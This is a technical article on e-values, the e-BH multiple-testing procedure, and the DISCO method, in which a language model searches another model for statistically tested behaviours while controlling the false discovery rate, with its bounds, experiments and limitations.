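An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. In *E-values*, Vovk and Wang (2019) describe it as the result of a bet against the null hypothesis with a stake of 1. By Markov's inequality, if the null hypothesis is true, the e-value is 20 or more at most 5% of the time, so a large e-value is grounds for rejecting the hypothesis.

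For the 1% limit, suppose a gambler bets that the harm rate is 0.5%. Each harmful output halves the gambler's money, and each harmless one multiplies it by 0.995/0.99, or about 1.005. At a true rate of 1%, the expected multiplier is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.995/0.99 = 1, and at higher rates it is lower. The running product of these multipliers is therefore an e-value whenever the developer stops. If the model's rate is at or above the limit, Ville's theorem gives the product at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

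The developer can now clear the model after 595 harmless outputs, and each harmful output adds about 138 to that number. At a true rate of 0.5%, the test takes about 1,900 outputs on average, a third as many as Lai's intervals need. But the bet is poorly chosen for a true rate of 0.8%. The gambler then tends to lose money, so the developer will probably never clear the model, even though it meets the limit.

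Multiplying e-values is valid as long as each new one has an expected value of at most 1 given everything that came before. Wang and Ramdas (2020) point out in *False discovery rate control with e-values* that this lets other researchers build on an inconclusive result. For example, an outside auditor could multiply a developer's e-value of 3 by an e-value from new outputs.

A team that has p-values can convert them with the formula

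e = κ·p^(κ−1),

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the team fixes in advance. The integral of this function over p from 0 to 1 is exactly 1, so a valid p-value gives a valid e-value. With κ = 0.5 the formula is 1/(2√p), which turns p-values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.5 into e-values of 5, 2.2 and 0.7. Four separate batches with p = 0.05 give a product of 25, enough to reject at the 5% level.

For a single batch, the conversion from p-values to e-values loses evidence. A p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5, and the best general way to turn an e-value e back into a p-value is to take 1/e, which gives 0.2.

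### Benjamini-Hochberg with e-values

Wang and Ramdas's e-BH procedure adapts the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to e-values. It orders the m e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least m/(αk), and rejects the hypotheses with the k largest e-values. This is the same as applying Benjamini-Hochberg to the values 1/e, but the FDR guarantee holds under any dependence between the tests.

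The proof is short. If the procedure rejects R hypotheses, each rejected e-value E is at least m/(αR), so 1/R is at most αE/m. Each false rejection adds 1/R to the false share of rejections, so the false share is at most the sum of αE/m over all m₀ true null hypotheses. Each of these e-values has an expected value of at most 1, so the FDR, which is the expected false share, is at most αm₀/m. Expected values add under any dependence, so the bound holds without a condition like PRDS.

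It also lets a team remove findings after seeing the list. Doing so can break the ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee, but here the FDR bound still holds as long as every remaining e-value is at least m/(αR), where R is the number of findings left.

The e-BH method requires strong evidence. In a suite of 200 tests at α = 0.05, a single rejection requires an e-value of at least 4,000, and 20 rejections require e-values of at least 200 each. With κ = 0.5, an e-value of 200 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.000006, whereas Benjamini-Yekutieli would make the same 20 rejections with p-values as large as 0.00085. A team with one finished p-value per test should therefore use Benjamini-Yekutieli. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025) notes that Benjamini-Hochberg and Benjamini-Yekutieli are both special cases of e-BH, but they correspond to different conversions from p-values to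 e-values.

*Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) also describes e-BH as conservative in practice, with an FDR often far below the target. Part of the reason is that e-BH only checks whether an e-value passes m/α, m/(2α) and so on, and ignores any excess. If the team knows how the e-values are distributed under the null hypothesis, it can scale them up to compensate. Wang and Ramdas call this boosting.

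### How DISCO searches for behaviours

DISCO, a method from Google DeepMind, uses e-values to control the FDR when a language model searches for behaviours in another model. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, define a behaviour as a pattern that a statistical test can check. For example, an image generator might draw orange cats more than 20% of the time when the prompt doesn't mention a colour. The search works as follows:

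1. A language model called the selector chooses a hypothesis, either a new one or one that needs more evidence.
2. For a new hypothesis, a model fixes the statistical test and the null rate before it sees any outputs. They stay the same in later batches.
3. A separate model call writes a batch of prompts, for example 30. The target model responds, and a grader labels the responses.
4. The test gives a p-value for that batch alone. DISCO converts it to κ·p^(κ−1) and multiplies the hypothesis's running e-value by the result.
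5. DISCO freezes the hypothesis, so that the selector can't choose it again, if its e-value has reached a set maximum or it has had a set number of batches. In the experiments with language and image models, these limits were 50 and 3. The search also abandoned hypotheses whose e-value fell below 0.99.
6. When the budget runs out, DISCO applies e-BH to all the hypotheses it tested.

The proof of e-BH treats the number of hypotheses, m, as fixed, but here m depends on how the search proceeds. A budget of 900 queries in batches of 30 allows at most 30 hypotheses, and the search will test fewer if it returns to some of them. If it tests 12, using m = 30 makes every e-BH threshold 2.5 times as high as using m = 12. Using the final count, however, can invalidate the proof. Suppose the selector reads the outputs and, when a true null hypothesis gets a large e-value by chance, uses the remaining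 queries on it instead of testing new hypotheses. Large e-values for true nulls then tend to occur when m is small, and the expected value of E/m, where E is the e-value of a true null, can exceed 1/m₀ for any fixed number m₀ the team might have planned.

DISCO prevents this by hiding the outputs from the selector, which receives only the hypotheses, the past prompts and a coarse bin for each e-value. The simplest version has two bins, one for e-values below the maximum and one for those that have reached it. Given the bins, the exact e-value of a true null is independent of how many hypotheses the search will test.

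### The bound and its simulated terms

The FDR bound has two parts. If no true null reaches the maximum, the e-BH proof works as before, except that the expected e-value is now E_A, the expected value for a true null that has stayed below the maximum. If some true null does reach it, the proof assumes the worst case, in which every rejection is false. Each true null reaches the maximum with probability at most P_H, and the search tests at most K hypotheses. Adding the two parts gives

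FDR ≤ α·E_A + K·P_H.

Madras and colleagues calculated the bound for α = 0.05 and K = 30 under several settings.

| κ | Maximum e-value | Maximum batches | Bins | P_H | E_A | FDR bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 3 | 2 | 0.0026 | 0.75 | 12% |
| 0.2 | 200 | 10 | 2 | 0.00097 | 0.82 | 7.0% |
| 0.2 | 200 | 3 | 3 | 0.00056 | 5.3 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 200 | 3 | 2 | 0.00006 | 1.00 | 5.2% |

A third bin gives the selector more information, but it raises E_A because the worst case is now a true null in the highest bin below the maximum. When the bound exceeds 5%, a team has to run e-BH at a lower level to keep the FDR at 5%.

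Neither E_A nor P_H has a simple formula, so Madras and colleagues estimate both from 100,000 simulated sequences of null p-values. They describe the simulation error as orders of magnitude smaller than α, but it matters more once multiplied by K. In the first row of the table, P_H has a standard error of about 0.00016, which adds about half a percentage point of uncertainty to the bound. They suggest upper confidence limits to account for this. Ville's theorem gives P_H ≤ 1/50 in the first row without simulation, but 30 × 1/50 is 60%, so the bound would be useless.

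The experiments used a version of the bound calculated after the search, from the number of hypotheses and batches it used. This version keeps the expected share of rejections that are false at or below α as long as no true null reaches the maximum. Madras and colleagues put the probability that none does at about 97% on average. If every rejection in the other 3% of runs were false, the overall FDR could be about 13% for a nominal level of 10%.

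### What the experiments found

Madras and colleagues tested DISCO on two text tasks and three image tasks:

- Word Count: for which dishes does a model write a longer recipe in French than in English?
- Hedging: on which topics does a model omit words that express uncertainty?
- Cats: which prompts produce cats of a particular colour unusually often?
- Handedness: which activities lead to too many right-handed people?
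- Symmetry: which patterns can a model reflect correctly across a vertical line?

Gemini, GPT and Claude models ran the searches, which targeted Gemini and GPT models. None of the tasks involves dangerous behaviour, but a safety team could search for harmful patterns in the same way.

The first five searches used no statistical tests. They ranged from asking the target model about its own behaviour to running an investigator agent that keeps a log and adapts its prompts. Their average false discovery rates (FDRs) were roughly 0.4 to 0.95. In one case, self-report produced the hypothesis that an image model completes fewer than 90% of complex patterns correctly, but the model succeeded on 99 of 100 new prompts.

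In the next experiment, half of each search's query budget was used to test its findings on new queries, using e-BH at α = 0.1. The FDR fell sharply, but the searches made 36% fewer true discoveries on average for the same number of queries. The table shows the results for two of the searches, for DISCO, and for a similar method that fixes m at its maximum before the search.

| Method | FDR, text | FDR, images | True discoveries, text | True discoveries, images |
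|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 93% | 67% | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Self-report with e-BH | 1% | 19% | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| Investigator agent | 27% | 53% | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Investigator agent with e-BH | 2% | 10% | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Fixed m | 1% | 0% | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| DISCO | 0% | 1% | 7.1 | 6.9 |

DISCO made over 60% more true discoveries than the fixed-m method. The DISCO results average two versions, one with three bins and one that shows the selector everything but has a looser bound. Hiding the outputs from the selector doesn't seem to have hurt, since the version with three bins made 8.9 true discoveries on the text tasks and the other made 5.3. On Symmetry, however, DISCO and the fixed-m method each made about one true discovery, while the investigator agent without tests made 2.3.

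A simpler rule, which rejects any hypothesis as soon as its e-value exceeds 1/α, did about as well as DISCO on these tasks, with an estimated FDR of 1%. But the simpler rule has no FDR guarantee, and it failed in a simulation where real behaviours were rare. DISCO kept the FDR below its target in that simulation at all four levels tested. The simulation is the most direct check of DISCO's guarantee because it was the only test where it was known which behaviours were real.

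### How the study estimated the FDR

There is no list of true behaviours for real models, so Madras and colleagues tried to replicate each discovery with 100 new queries and counted it as true if the new p-value was at most 0.05. Their main FDR estimate is due to John Storey. A true null gives a p-value above 0.5 about half the time, so they estimated the number of false discoveries as twice the number of replications with p-values above 0.5.

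Replication can miss small effects. In Word Count, the null hypothesis is that the English recipe is shorter in at most 10% of cases. If the true rate for some kind of dish were 15%, a replication with 100 pairs of recipes would give a p-value above 0.05 more than half the time. The Storey estimate is less affected by small effects like this, because the p-value would rarely exceed 0.5.

A more serious limitation is that the model that ran the search also ran the replication, including the grading. If it consistently mislabels some outputs, it can confirm a false discovery. The low FDRs therefore show that DISCO's findings are repeatable with that model, not that they are correct. Madras and colleagues also warn that a behaviour may not generalise to prompts generated in other ways.

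### What grader errors and model updates would do

DISCO's guarantee requires a valid p-value from every batch. Systematic grader errors can make the p-values invalid, and the resulting inflation compounds because e-values are multiplied across batches. Suppose the true rate equals the null rate of 10%, but false flags raise the graded rate to 13%. With batches of 30 and κ = 0.5, each batch multiplies the e-value by about 1.66 on average instead of 1, so the expected e-value after three batches is about 4.6. Wang and Ramdas show that the FDR bound for e-BH grows in proportion to this expected value, so the bound at a nominal level of 10% could rise to 46% if all the true nulls had this problem.

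Checking at any time is safe only when each bet is fair, and unfair bets do more damage over longer sequences. In the earlier bet on a harm rate, suppose the true rate is exactly 1% and the grader misses half of the harmful outputs. The expected e-value after 1,000 outputs is then about 12, and with enough outputs the developer will almost certainly clear the model.

DISCO uses one model call to write all the prompts in a batch, so they may resemble one another. If they do, a binomial test that treats them as independent can also give an invalid p-value, as it can with clustered benchmark items.

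The second assumption is memoryless sampling, meaning each output depends only on its own prompt. A fixed model without memory between requests satisfies this assumption, but a chatbot that remembers past conversations does not, because prompts for one hypothesis could affect the outputs for another. A grader that keeps earlier outputs in its context could create the same dependence.

If the provider updates the target model during the search, the e-value stays valid as long as the null hypothesis is true of both versions. But if only the old version had the behaviour, batches from that version can keep the e-value high after the behaviour has disappeared. The rejection is then correct for the search as a whole but doesn't apply to the current version. An update between the search and the replication can make a real discovery look false. A grader update is more dangerous, since new false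 flags can invalidate the p-values even if the target model hasn't changed.

DISCO also assumes a known distribution for the p-values of true nulls, which it needs to simulate E_A and P_H. Madras and colleagues randomise their p-values to make them uniform, but this works only when the true rate equals the null rate. If the null hypothesis is "at most 10%" and the true rate is 5%, the null is still true but its p-values tend to be larger. This is probably harmless, because it makes a false rejection less likely. They prove that in the version with two bins and no boosting, E_A is at most 1 for any valid p-values that are independent across batches. But the experiments used boosting, which relies on the exact distribution. Grader errors also change that distribution, and if they favour the hypothesis, the simulated P_H will be too low.

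### Where control slipped

The e-BH step did not keep the FDR below 10% for every search. On Handedness, the estimated FDR was 29% for self-report with e-BH (95% interval 19% to 42%) and between 17% and 21% for three of the other four searches. On Cats, it was 17% for self-report with e-BH. DISCO's own estimates were at most 2% on every task.

Madras and colleagues suggest that some of the hypotheses were invalid. A search can produce any hypothesis that can be put into words, and the prompts for the simpler searches may have been worse at ensuring that hypotheses were precise and testable. This is plausible, because a vague hypothesis can lead to different prompts or grading criteria in the test and the replication. Self-report, for example, produced the hypothesis that a model did better on patterns aligned with a vertical line than with a horizontal one, although the task contained only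 vertical lines.
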